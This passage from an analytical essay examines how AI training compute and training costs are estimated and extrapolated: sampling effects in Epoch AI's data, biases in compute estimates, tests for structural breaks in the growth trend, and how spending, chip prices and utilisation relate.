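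A single new model can change the GPT growth rate considerably. On the current list, growth across GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 12x a year. Adding GPT-4.5 lowers the rate to 9x.

### How a median can rise 48-fold in a year

Some researchers skip the fitted line and compare one year's models with the next. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, took this approach to model how nations compete over AI. They drew on Epoch AI's notable models and used the median, the model in the middle when all are ranked by compute. Their supplement also lists the mean and the maximum for each year, which give very different growth factors:

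| Statistic | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 48x | 1.35x |
| Mean | 3.0x | 6.5x |
| Maximum | 0.76x | 13x |

Clancy and Naugle attribute the 48-fold rise to the arrival and rapid development of large language models. They set it aside and use 1.35x a year as their estimate from notable models, alongside a range of 2.4x to 3.0x a year from an analysis of hardware costs. Over five years, 1.35x a year compounds to 4.5-fold growth, while 48x a year would compound to about 250 million-fold.

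Much of the jump comes from a change in the sample. On Epoch AI's current list, 24 of the 64 models from 2023 took less than 10²² FLOP to train, compared with only 4 of the 54 from 2024. The small 2023 models include ones for proteins, sound and images. Without the small models in either year, the median still rises fast, but about 11-fold instead of 48-fold.

Developers kept releasing small models in 2024, but the database may contain too few of them from its newest years. Small models are less likely to meet the criteria for notability or to have public documentation, as Epoch AI points out in its projections of how many models will pass various compute thresholds. Recent ones may also be missing because a paper needs time to collect 1,000 citations, while a large commercial model can qualify at once through its many users. Recent growth may therefore look too steep until more small models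 have enough citations to be included.

The median's slow growth in 2025 is equally misleading about the largest models. Just over half of that year's models on the current list took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and many of these came from Chinese developers. But Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 account for about 70 percent of the compute in Clancy and Naugle's 2025 sample, which explains why the mean rose 6.5-fold. The number of models with compute figures also fell from 65 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, so each median is based on less data than the one before.

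### Missing models

Epoch AI's database has more than 2,700 models, but its current trend line uses only 428 of them. The gaps are largest among recent models from leading developers, where forecasters most need data. The list that accompanies the trend ends in September 2025. It has no Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, and no estimate for OpenAI's o1, o3 or GPT-5.

Companies that keep their compute secret may train larger or smaller models than those that publish it. The trend is too flat at the end if the missing models are larger, and too steep if they are smaller.

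Other models are missing because their developers have not released them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The last scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A database organised by release date adds such models late or never, so if companies begin holding models back for longer, measured growth will slow even if actual growth does not.

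### Errors that change the slope

Random errors in compute estimates largely cancel out in a fit to all notable models, but not in a fit to only the largest models, because a model is more likely to be included if its compute is overestimated.

Suppose ten models used the same amount of compute and researchers estimate each one separately. With Epoch AI's threefold error band for well-documented models, the highest of the ten estimates will typically be 2.8 times the true value. With the 31-fold band for speculative estimates, it will be about 25 times the true value. This is an extreme case because real models use different amounts of compute. But well-documented models have become rarer at the frontier, so a trend fitted to record-setting models could rise slightly faster than actual compute, even if each estimate is unbiased.

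Errors in one direction do more damage if they grow over time. Suppose that researchers estimate compute correctly in the first year of a three-year period, but that their figures drift upwards until they are three times too high at the end:

1. The error multiplies the apparent growth over three years by 3.
2. The cube root of 3 is 1.44, so each year's growth factor is 1.44 times too high.
3. True growth of 4x a year looks like 5.8x, and measured growth of 5x a year corresponds to true growth of only 3.5x.
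4. A five-year forecast from the last estimate starts three times too high and then grows too fast by 1.44⁵, or 6.2. The result is about 19 times too high.

An error that stays at threefold throughout would leave the slope unchanged and make the same forecast three times too high.

Drift in the estimates distorts the fitted growth rate less when the window is longer. Suppose the models are spread evenly over time, and the estimates are correct until three years before the end, then drift upward until they are three times too high. A six-year fit overstates the annual growth factor by 20 percent, and a fifteen-year fit by only 4 percent. Even with a long window, though, a forecast that starts from the latest model starts three times too high.

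### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Until recently, outsiders had little evidence of whether their compute estimates for commercial models were too high or too low. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Public estimates had typically been too high.

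The limit includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, attributes this clarification to McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would affect Anthropic more than most developers because it would cover more Claude models. At least some of these models were therefore probably trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

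One public estimate shows how large the error could be. In the same LessWrong thread, commenter Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov now thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10²⁶, which would make the old guess at least three times too high. This is partly because Nesov had assumed that Anthropic used an 8-bit number format, when it may have used a 16-bit one, which is more precise but slower to process. For the same hardware and training time, assuming 8-bit instead of 16-bit doubles the estimated FLOP on older chips and would multiply it by 4.4 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

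Compute estimates based on benchmark scores could also become less accurate over time, because some developers may train more efficiently than others. McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A model trained unusually efficiently scores higher than others with the same compute, so an estimate that assumes the efficiency of other models will be too high. The error grows as the developer's lead in efficiency grows.

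The direct effect on existing trend lines is small. The four Claude models on Epoch AI's current list date from 2023 to early 2025, before the models that Anthropic described. Even if all four estimates were three times too high, correcting them would change the 4.7x annual growth rate for notable models by less than 1 percent. The correction would be larger only if estimates for other developers had drifted in the same way, and Anthropic's statement is not evidence that they have. If estimates across developers had drifted to three times too high over the last three years, the rate for frontier language models since 2020 would fall from 5x a year to about 4.2x, and the rate for notable models since 2010 would fall from 4.7x to about 4.5x.

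The disclosure matters more for Anthropic's own trend, but it does not show how fast the company's compute has grown. If a Claude model of August 2026 took exactly 10²⁶ FLOP to train, compute grew 2.1x a year from Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in February 2025. If that estimate was three times too high, compute grew 4.4x a year. Growth of 2.1x would be a sharp slowdown compared with the industry trend, while 4.4x would be no slowdown. A forecaster would need true figures for at least two dates to know which rate is right.

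The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and uses a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0. These are the Claude models most likely to enter a top-ten sample.

A deeper problem is the rule for selecting models. Epoch AI ranked them by compute partly because the result matched its intuition about which models were at the frontier. That worked while the largest models were usually also the most capable. Now some Claude models have advanced the frontier of capabilities with less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, an older model. A sample of the most capable models would show much slower growth in compute. If a leading model in August 2026 took 10²⁶ FLOP, growth since GPT-4 in March 2023 would be only 1.6x a year, or 2.2x if it took 3 × 10²⁶. Both rates are calculated from two points and have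 the weaknesses of that method, but they suggest that the largest models and the most capable models are now two different samples.

### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

Some counts of training compute cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. This made little difference while later stages used little compute. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning, one of those later stages, probably took less than 10 percent as much compute for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, as the pretraining of GPT-4o. But reinforcement learning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew 4x to 5x a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning would match pretraining compute within four to seven months.

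Leaving out reinforcement learning compute can hide a large part of the growth. For example, a model's reinforcement learning might add 10 percent to its pretraining compute. If its successor a year later uses 4.5 times as much compute for pretraining, and an equal amount for reinforcement learning, pretraining compute has grown 4.5x but total compute has grown 8.2x. This error is in the opposite direction from the overestimates of Claude's compute. It is also temporary, because pretraining and total compute grow at the same rate again once reinforcement learning's share stops changing.

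The shift also changed which models OpenAI chose to train. GPT-4.5 was mainly a larger pretraining run, with an estimated 5.5 times the compute of GPT-4o. Kaplan compared such models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports scores of 127 for GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5 and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, so most of the difference in their scores came from later training. If o1's base model was the same size as GPT-4o's, o1 beat GPT-4.5 with about a fifth of the compute.

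OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. Each earlier flagship had been larger than the one before. If GPT-5 took half as much compute as GPT-4.5, adding it to the GPT series lowers the series' annual growth from 9x to about 7x. A sample limited to record-setting models would leave GPT-5 out, so its growth rate would not change. A top-ten sample would include GPT-5 if it took more than about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

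## Can the data show whether growth has changed pace?

Growth in training compute seems to have sped up in a sample of notable models but slowed down in a sample of frontier models. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the compute of notable models grew 3.2x a year up to June 2020, but 4.1x a year over the whole period to May 2024. For frontier models, including the last four years lowered the rate from 6.9x to 5.3x a year.

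If growth has changed pace, a long window mixes two rates and may describe neither. A short window covers only recent growth, but it contains fewer models over less time, so its estimate of the growth rate is much less precise.

### How precision depends on the length of the window

The standard error of a slope is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value that results from scatter alone. For a least-squares line it is

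standard error = s / √(sum of squared distances from the average date)

Here s is the typical gap between a model and the line, in orders of magnitude. If n models are spread evenly over T years, their squared distance from the average date is T²/12 on average, so the sum is n × T²/12. The formula becomes

standard error = s × √12 / (T × √n)

A longer window gives a more precise estimate of the growth rate because the dates lie further apart and there are more models. If the number of models per year is constant, the total number n is proportional to the window length T, and the standard error is proportional to T^(−3/2). Halving the window therefore multiplies the standard error by 2^(3/2), or about 2.8.

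The formula comes close to Epoch AI's result for notable models. The study had 333 compute estimates over 14.4 years, and they typically deviate from the trend by a factor of 65, so s is about 1.8 orders of magnitude. That gives a standard error of 0.024 and a 90 percent interval from 3.8x to 4.5x. Epoch AI's own interval, from 3.7x to 4.6x, is slightly wider, partly because most of the models are recent and so their dates are closer together.

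The interval for the last 27 months alone runs from 1.5x to 11.8x a year. On a logarithmic scale, it is about nine times wider than the interval for the longer window, which covers 6.4 times as much time. It would have been 16 times wider if the number of models per year had been constant. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 8 at the bottom of the 27-month interval and about 230,000 at the top.

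A change of pace therefore takes years to detect. Suppose the database gains 50 notable models a year with the same scatter as before. If growth fell to 2x a year, the 90 percent interval would typically exclude 4x after about three years of new data. If growth fell from 5x to 4x, it would take about six years.

These calculations also assume, optimistically, that each model's gap from the line is unrelated to the others. Models released around the same time often use the same generation of chips, and many of their values are estimates based on the same assumptions, so if one model lies above the line, its neighbours probably do too. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive gaps, 300 models give about as much information on the slope as 100 independent ones, and the interval should be 1.7 times wider. A bootstrap that draws models one at a time breaks up these clusters, so its intervals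 are also too narrow.

### Four curves for the same data

Epoch AI compared four descriptions of how compute has grown:

- A simple exponential has one constant growth rate and is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.
- A kinked exponential changes its growth rate at a break, where two straight lines meet.
- A discontinuous exponential also has two lines, but they need not meet, so compute can jump or drop at the break.
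- A hyperbolic curve has a growth rate that keeps rising, which would take it to infinity at a finite date.

A line with a break always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, because it can bend towards random scatter. Comparing the curves fairly requires a penalty for this flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) supplies one:

BIC = n × ln(average squared gap) + p × ln(n)

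The number of parameters is p, and a lower BIC is better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 5.8 points. A kink adds two parameters, the second slope and the break date, so it has to reduce the average squared gap by at least 3.4 percent to lower the BIC. As a rule of thumb, a difference of less than 2 points means little, and one of more than 5 is strong evidence.

Epoch AI cross-validated the curves by dividing the models into ten groups, fitting each curve to nine of them and measuring how well it predicted the tenth, until every group had been left out once. The models left out are scattered throughout the period, so this tests how well a curve fills gaps in the record, which is easier than predicting the future. Epoch AI also drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and counted how often each curve had a better BIC than the straight line.

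For notable models, no curve was clearly better than the simple exponential. The BIC was 6 points worse for the kinked line, 9 points worse for the line with a discontinuity and 3 points worse for the hyperbolic curve. The cross-validation errors were almost identical. The kinked line ranked first in 42 percent of bootstrap samples, but this probably overstates the support for it, because a bootstrap sample contains some models several times and a flexible curve can improve its score by fitting those repeated models closely.

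Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration. The best-fitting kink was in December 2018, with growth of 5.6x a year afterwards, but the interval for its date runs from November 2013 to October 2023. The interval for the later growth rate runs from 3.9x to about 107,000x a year. The upper limit is absurdly high, probably because in some samples the kink falls near the end of the data and a steep line is fitted to a handful of models.

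### The slowdown of frontier models around 2018

The result was much clearer for frontier models. The table shows Epoch AI's fits with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. A negative number in the BIC column favours the curve over a straight line.

| Sample | Curve | BIC difference | Cross-validation error | Break | Growth after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo | Straight line | 0 | 0.74 | – | 5.3x throughout |
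| With AlphaGo | Kink | −38 | 0.63 | January 2018 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) |
| With AlphaGo | Discontinuity | −44 | 0.60 | June 2018 | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |
| With AlphaGo | Hyperbolic | +37 | 1.02 | – | – |
| Without AlphaGo | Straight line | 0 | 0.53 | – | 5.3x throughout |
| Without AlphaGo | Kink | −21 | 0.51 | January 2018 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Without AlphaGo | Discontinuity | −19 | 0.54 | August 2018 | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |
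| Without AlphaGo | Hyperbolic | +39 | 0.76 | – | – |

Both curves with a break did better than the straight line in every bootstrap sample, with or without the AlphaGo programs. The discontinuous curve also did best for every definition of the frontier from the top 5 to the top 20.

The size of the slowdown is much less certain. Estimates of growth after the break range from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, and forecasts based on them differ about sixfold after five years. The lowest estimate comes from fitting a kinked line to data that includes the two AlphaGo programs, which flatten the line after the break. If the fit allows a discontinuity, the second line starts lower and rises faster, at 4.4x a year. Epoch AI preferred the fit without the programs, which gives 4.2x, and its newer, far lower estimates for both programs make that choice look even better.

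But cross-validation supports that fit only weakly. Without AlphaGo, the kink reduces the prediction error from 0.53 to 0.51, and the discontinuity slightly increases it. The interval for growth after the discontinuity also includes 5.3x, the rate for the whole period. For Google DeepMind's largest models, BIC favoured a discontinuity by 34 points, but adding one made predictions worse, and Epoch AI kept the straight line. The recent growth rate for these models was 3.5x with a kink and 5.2x with a discontinuity, compared with 4.9x overall, so whether growth appeared to have slowed down or sped up depended on the curve.

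Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, found a similar slowdown after about 2017 in a different sample, which included every model that used at least 10 percent as much compute as the previous record-holder. (Epoch AI describes the rule as within 10 percent of the record, which would be far stricter.) A kinked line scored 32 points better on BIC than a straight one. Because Lohn also used Epoch AI's database, the two results are not independent.

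Epoch AI and Lohn also explain the slowdown differently. Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small relative to the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly on modest clusters of graphics chips, but beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI is not confident in this account. Lohn pointed to rising costs and diminishing returns, and noted that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

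Those explanations lead to different forecasts, because a shortage of large clusters could cause a single drop to a slower rate, while diminishing returns could keep slowing growth. So far the evidence fits a single drop better. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and GPT-5 followed GPT-4 after about 880 days, rather than the 2,000 that another doubling of the gap between releases would have implied. But Lohn also thought it unlikely that anyone could return to the trend of the 2010s, and according to the available figures, nobody has. If compute had grown 6.9x a year from GPT-3, the largest model would have used 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025, about 12 times Grok 4's compute.

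### Why searching for a break makes it look more certain

The standard test for a break is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. It compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after a given date:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

S₁ is the sum of squared gaps for the single line, S₂ is the sum for the two separate lines, and k is the number of parameters in each line, here two. A large F means splitting the data improves the fit by more than would usually happen by chance.

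This reasoning works only if the researcher chose the date without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists "know" that growth slowed in 1974 because they have seen the figures, so a test for a break in that year is no longer fair. Choosing the date with the largest F also makes the test unfair. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, applied to ten unrelated dates, gives at least one false alarm 40 percent of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so each extra date still raises the rate, but by less than if the dates were unrelated.

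Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured the effect for US economic output, which economists also model as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The conventional threshold for significance at the 5 percent level was an F statistic of 3.1. Christiano simulated 1,000 series with no break and found that the correct threshold was 5.5 for a date fixed in advance at the middle of the series, and 10.2 for the date with the largest F. A researcher who searched all dates but used the conventional threshold would have found a false break 98 percent of the time. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, for early 1950. That would have looked significant at the 0.5 percent level if the date had been fixed in advance, but searching a series with no break would produce an F that large more than 40 percent of the time.

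Later tests account for the search. One, developed by the econometrician Donald Andrews, also uses the largest F but compares it with a higher threshold. Even this test can mislead in small samples. In an example from Hansen's *Structural Breaks* (2012), a test of US output gave a p-value of 0.008 with the standard large-sample formula but 0.106 with a bootstrap, so the result was no longer statistically significant.

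Hansen notes that Andrews's test also has little power to detect breaks near the end of the sample, a critical period for forecasters. Researchers usually exclude the first and last 15 percent of the data as possible break dates, because a break there would leave too few points on one side. If models were spread evenly from 2010 to May 2024, the search would stop in early 2022.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding several breaks at unknown dates. It fits every possible segment of the data and selects the combination with the smallest total squared gap between the data and the fit. For 333 models there are at most 55,611 segments, which a computer can check quickly. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend first testing whether there are any breaks, up to a limit such as five. If there is a break, they recommend testing whether adding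 another improves the fit enough to justify including it. In simulations, this sequential procedure estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria such as BIC.

AI growth may have changed pace more than once. A test for one break can miss a pause followed by a return to the old rate, a pattern the largest training runs appeared to follow between 2018 and 2021 on the older compute estimates. Epoch AI's kinked and discontinuous curves each allowed only one break. Looking for several breaks one at a time would not be a safe alternative. On a logarithmic scale, a change in growth rate is a break in a linear trend, and Casini and Perron report that this approach can fail for such breaks.

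For notable models, Epoch AI's chi-squared test gave a p-value of about 0.01 for a break, yet a straight line had the better BIC score. The search for a break date helps to explain this conflict, because Epoch AI had already selected the best date and the p-value therefore overstates the evidence. For frontier models, the p-values are below one in a million with or without AlphaGo, and the slowdown would probably remain significant after a correction for the search. Correlated errors are a more serious concern, because a run of unusually large models from a few companies can look like a change of trend.

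Uncertainty about the date of a break also makes the growth rate after it less certain. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at judging research experiments, applied a Chow test at each model's release date and placed a break in one of its measures in December 2025. Its interval for the doubling time after the break allows the break date to vary between bootstrap samples. Fixing the date would narrow the interval to 2.3–4.8 months, which still allows growth of anywhere from 5.7x to 37x a year.

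### When data from before a break improve a forecast

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) proved in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that even when growth has changed, including some data from before the change can reduce the expected forecast error.

The reason is that an estimate can be wrong in two ways. Older data pull it towards the old growth rate, which is bias. Leaving them out makes the estimate depend more on the scatter of a few recent models, which is variance. The expected squared error of the slope is the sum of the two:

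expected squared error = bias² + standard error²

Suppose that two years ago, growth in the compute of notable models fell from 8x to 4x a year, without a jump in level. As before, there are 50 models a year with a typical gap of 1.8 orders of magnitude. The table shows the growth rate a straight-line fit would give for windows of different lengths, with errors in orders of magnitude a year.

| Window | Central estimate of growth | Bias | Standard error | Combined error |
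|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, after the break only | 4.0x | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 years | 4.8x | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 4 years | 5.7x | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 6 years | 6.7x | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 10 years | 7.4x | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The two-year window is correct on average but has the largest combined error. Over five years, an error of 0.31 in the slope puts a forecast off by a factor of about 37, and an error of 0.19 by a factor of about 9. Even the ten-year window does better than the two-year one, although most of its data come from before growth changed pace.

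The advantage of including data from before the break shrinks as later data accumulate. If the break had happened five years ago, using only the later data would give an error of 0.08. Adding one year from before the break would reduce it to 0.06, but adding five would raise it to 0.15. Pesaran and Timmermann likewise found that older data help most when the break is small, when it is recent, and when the data became noisier after it.

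In practice, forecasters know neither the date nor the size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compared several methods on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations. One method estimated the best amount of older data to include, and it usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. Errors in the estimated date and size of the break cancelled out the theoretical gain from including older data. In one experiment with a small break after observation 25, the estimated break date averaged observation 16.

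No method was best in every case. When the relationship between the variables changed only slightly, it worked best to average forecasts over windows of many lengths without testing for a break. When the change was large, testing for a break and then using only the later data worked well. Hansen advises splitting the sample at the estimated break, arguing that more complicated procedures gain little.

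That advice suits the slowdown of 2018 better than a possible change in 2024 or 2025. Frontier models since 2018 provide several years of data, so there is little reason to include the faster growth of the early 2010s. After a more recent change, a window starting at the break would be short and noisy, and some older data would probably improve the estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann's results also assume that no new break occurs during the forecast period. That assumption is much safer for the one-step-ahead forecasts they tested than for a five-year forecast of AI development.

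## Why do costs and compute grow at different rates?

The training compute of frontier models has grown 4x to 5x a year, while the cost of training them has grown only about 2.4x. Both figures can be right, because a dollar buys more computation each year:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

Growth factors multiply, so if spending grows 2.4x a year and operations per dollar grow 1.4x, compute grows about 3.4x a year. Over five years, a budget growing 2.4x a year becomes about 80 times as large, while one growing 4.5x a year would become about 1,850 times as large.

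### Three ways to price a training run

The 2.4x figure comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They started with 276 notable models from October 2015 to December 2023 that had compute estimates, and kept the 41 that were among the ten largest at release. To price the hardware, they collected 142 historical prices for 24 types of chip.

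There are three estimates of the final training run's cost. The acquisition cost is the full price of buying the chips, servers and network. The amortised cost is the part of that value that the run uses up, plus electricity. The cloud cost is the price of renting the same chip time.

| Measure | Growth a year | 90% interval | Models | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 2.4x | 2.0x to 2.9x | 41 | What did this run use up? |
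| The same, without Google's chips | 3.0x | 2.4x to 3.7x | 22 | – |
| Cloud rental | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.1x | 36 | What would a developer without chips pay? |
| Acquisition | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.0x | 40 | How much capital does a developer need to start? |

For GPT-4, the acquisition cost was an estimated $800 million and the amortised cost $40 million. The amortised figure is so much lower because OpenAI could use the chips for other work before and after the run. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as newer ones offer more performance per dollar, by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

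value at start = purchase price / 10^(0.14 × age in years)

amortised cost ≈ value at start × length of run in years × 0.14 × ln 10

The last two factors multiply to 0.32, the rate at which value drains away at any moment. Suppose that GPT-4's chips had been available for 1.75 years when training began, and that the run took 90 days:

1. After 1.75 years, hardware bought for $800 million is worth $800 million / 10^0.245, or about $455 million.
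2. Ninety days is 0.25 years, and 0.25 × 0.32 is about 8 percent.
3. The run uses up 8 percent of $455 million, or $36 million. Electricity brings the total close to $40 million.

Estimates based on cloud prices were on average about twice the amortised estimates, because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private prices. The few published bills suggest that the amortised method may underestimate costs. Meta's OPT-175B cost about $2 million to train according to its training log, compared with estimates of $1.5 million from cloud prices and $0.7 million from amortisation. But if every estimate were off by the same proportion, the growth rate would not change. Cottier and colleagues varied the rate at which chips lose value from 0.10 to 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, which changed the average cost by between −15 and +30 percent but left the growth rate much the same.

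Google's chips had a larger effect. Google designs its own AI chips, TPUs, and does not sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost the company. Their estimate was roughly $5,000 per chip for every generation from 2015 to 2021, while the price of Nvidia's data-centre chips rose from $5,000 to $15,000 over a similar period. Nearly half the models in the sample used TPUs, so the flat TPU cost probably lowers the overall growth rate of costs. It also makes Google's models look cheap for the compute they used. Gemini Ultra took about 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, but its estimated cost was $30 million, a quarter less than GPT-4's.

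The choice of models affects the growth trend less for cost than for compute. Cottier and colleagues compared four ways of picking frontier models, and three gave similar cost trends. The fourth, which selected models by how far they stood above the long-run compute trend, gave slower growth because it excluded many of the earlier models. Taking the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10 also made little difference.

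### Why the published rates don't multiply out

Compute grows faster than cost because each dollar buys more compute over time. If performance per dollar improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.38x, and costs grow 2.4x a year, compute grows 3.3x a year. But Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth among the ten largest models since 2018 found a rate of 4.2x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 3.7x to 4.6x. After five years, the higher rate gives about three times as much compute as the lower one.

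Some of the gap could be due to chance, because the interval for cost growth, multiplied by 1.38, runs from 2.8x to 4.0x and overlaps with the interval for compute. Differences between the samples could explain more of it. Without Google's chips, costs grew 3.0x a year. Multiplying that by 1.38 gives 4.1x, which almost closes the gap, though the comparison is fair only if compute grew at the usual pace in those 22 models. Estimates of compute growth also vary, and one of Epoch AI's 2024 fits put it at only 3.3x a year after 2018.

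There is also a real omission in the hardware rate. It covers only arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and developers have switched to 16-bit numbers, which chips process much faster. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge this without estimating the effect. The chip prices and speeds in their appendix allow a rough estimate:

| Nvidia chip | Release | Trillion operations a second | Price | Billion operations a second per dollar |
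|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | November 2014 | 8 (32-bit) | $5,000 | 1.6 |
| P100 | June 2016 | 19 (16-bit) | $5,699 | 3.3 |
| V100 | March 2018 | 125 (16-bit) | $11,458 | 10.9 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 312 (16-bit) | $15,000 | 20.8 |

From the K80 to the A100, operations per dollar grew about 1.6x a year, which raises the product to 3.8x. Much of that gain came in one jump with the V100, Nvidia's first chip with special circuits for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks. From the V100 to the A100, the rate fell back to about 1.35x. The same jump may also show up in Epoch AI's breakdown, where chip speed grew 1.6x a year in data from 2017 on, but 1.4x in data from 2018 on.

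Chip utilisation also rose, by 1.1x a year (1.0x to 1.2x) among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates. Including it brings the product to 2.4 × 1.6 × 1.1, or 4.2x a year. The exact match with the growth in compute is partly luck, because the three rates come from different models and years and each is uncertain. Still, the changes in number formats and utilisation are large enough to explain the gap without any error in the cost or compute data.

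Gains from lower precision and higher utilisation are a poor basis for extrapolation, because developers can switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers only once and utilisation can't rise above 100 percent. Unless even lower precision or some other improvement replaces these gains, the same growth in spending will produce slower growth in compute than it did in the past.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

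Growth in compute can also be broken down without using prices. Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a frontier training run grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, which is below the measured growth in compute because Epoch AI lacked some of the values for many models. In the models with all three values, the product grew 4.3x a year, in line with the measured growth.

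The simplest explanation for compute growing faster than cost is that an hour on a leading chip buys more computation each year. Chip-hours, the number of chips times the length of the training run, grew about 2.6x a year, close to the growth in amortised costs (2.4x) and cloud costs (2.5x). Each year, an hour on a leading chip has therefore cost roughly the same, while the chip has become about 1.4 times faster.

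Doubling the length of a training run doubles the chip-hours and roughly doubles the amortised cost, but it doesn't change the acquisition cost, which is the cluster's purchase price. Acquisition cost should therefore grow more slowly than amortised cost while runs are getting longer. Cottier and colleagues used an estimate that training time grew 1.2x a year, so they divided the 2.4x growth in amortised cost by 1.2 and expected acquisition cost to grow 2.0x. Their direct estimate was 2.5x, and they attribute the mismatch to different models appearing in each analysis. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.53x for run length would have lowered the expected rate to 1.6x. The relation between the two costs and run length is exact for each model, but growth rates can depart from it widely when each comes from a different set of models.

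### A billion-dollar run by 2027

Cottier and colleagues extended their main trend from GPT-4, the most expensive model in their data. If costs grew 2.4x a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the largest publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The table repeats the calculation with other growth rates and starting costs.

| Starting cost, March 2023 | Growth a year | Cost at the start of 2027 | Reaches $1 billion |
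|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 2.0x | $560 million | November 2027 |
| $40 million | 2.4x | $1.1 billion | November 2026 |
| $40 million | 3.0x | $2.6 billion | February 2026 |
| $12 million | 2.4x | $330 million | spring 2028 |
| $160 million | 2.4x | $4.5 billion | spring 2025 |
| $80 million (cloud) | 2.5x | $2.6 billion | December 2025 |

Raising the growth rate from 2.0x to 3.0x brings the forecast date of the billion-dollar run forward by 21 months. The starting cost matters even more. Cottier and colleagues consider an amortised estimate for a model like GPT-4 accurate to within 0.3 to 4 times the stated value, and the two ends of that range give dates three years apart. The last row assumes that GPT-4's cloud cost was twice its amortised cost, as it was for the average model. Using the cloud cost makes the forecast date almost a year earlier.

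Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected costs to grow faster than the trend Cottier and colleagues found. They cite an April 2024 interview in which he said developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion within two years. Their trend line was at about $190 million at the end of 2024.

The best public evidence on a 2024 training run is for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range (the geometric mean) gives a cloud cost of about $390 million. The cost ranges from $130 million with every input at its lowest to $1.2 billion with every input at its highest, so Amodei's figure was possible but unlikely. The cloud trend in the table predicts about $480 million for February 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out.

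Grok 4's estimated cost also fits the trend, which predicts $670 million for July 2025. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so at 40 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $700 million. Both comparisons use cloud prices, and the amortised costs may have been about half as high.

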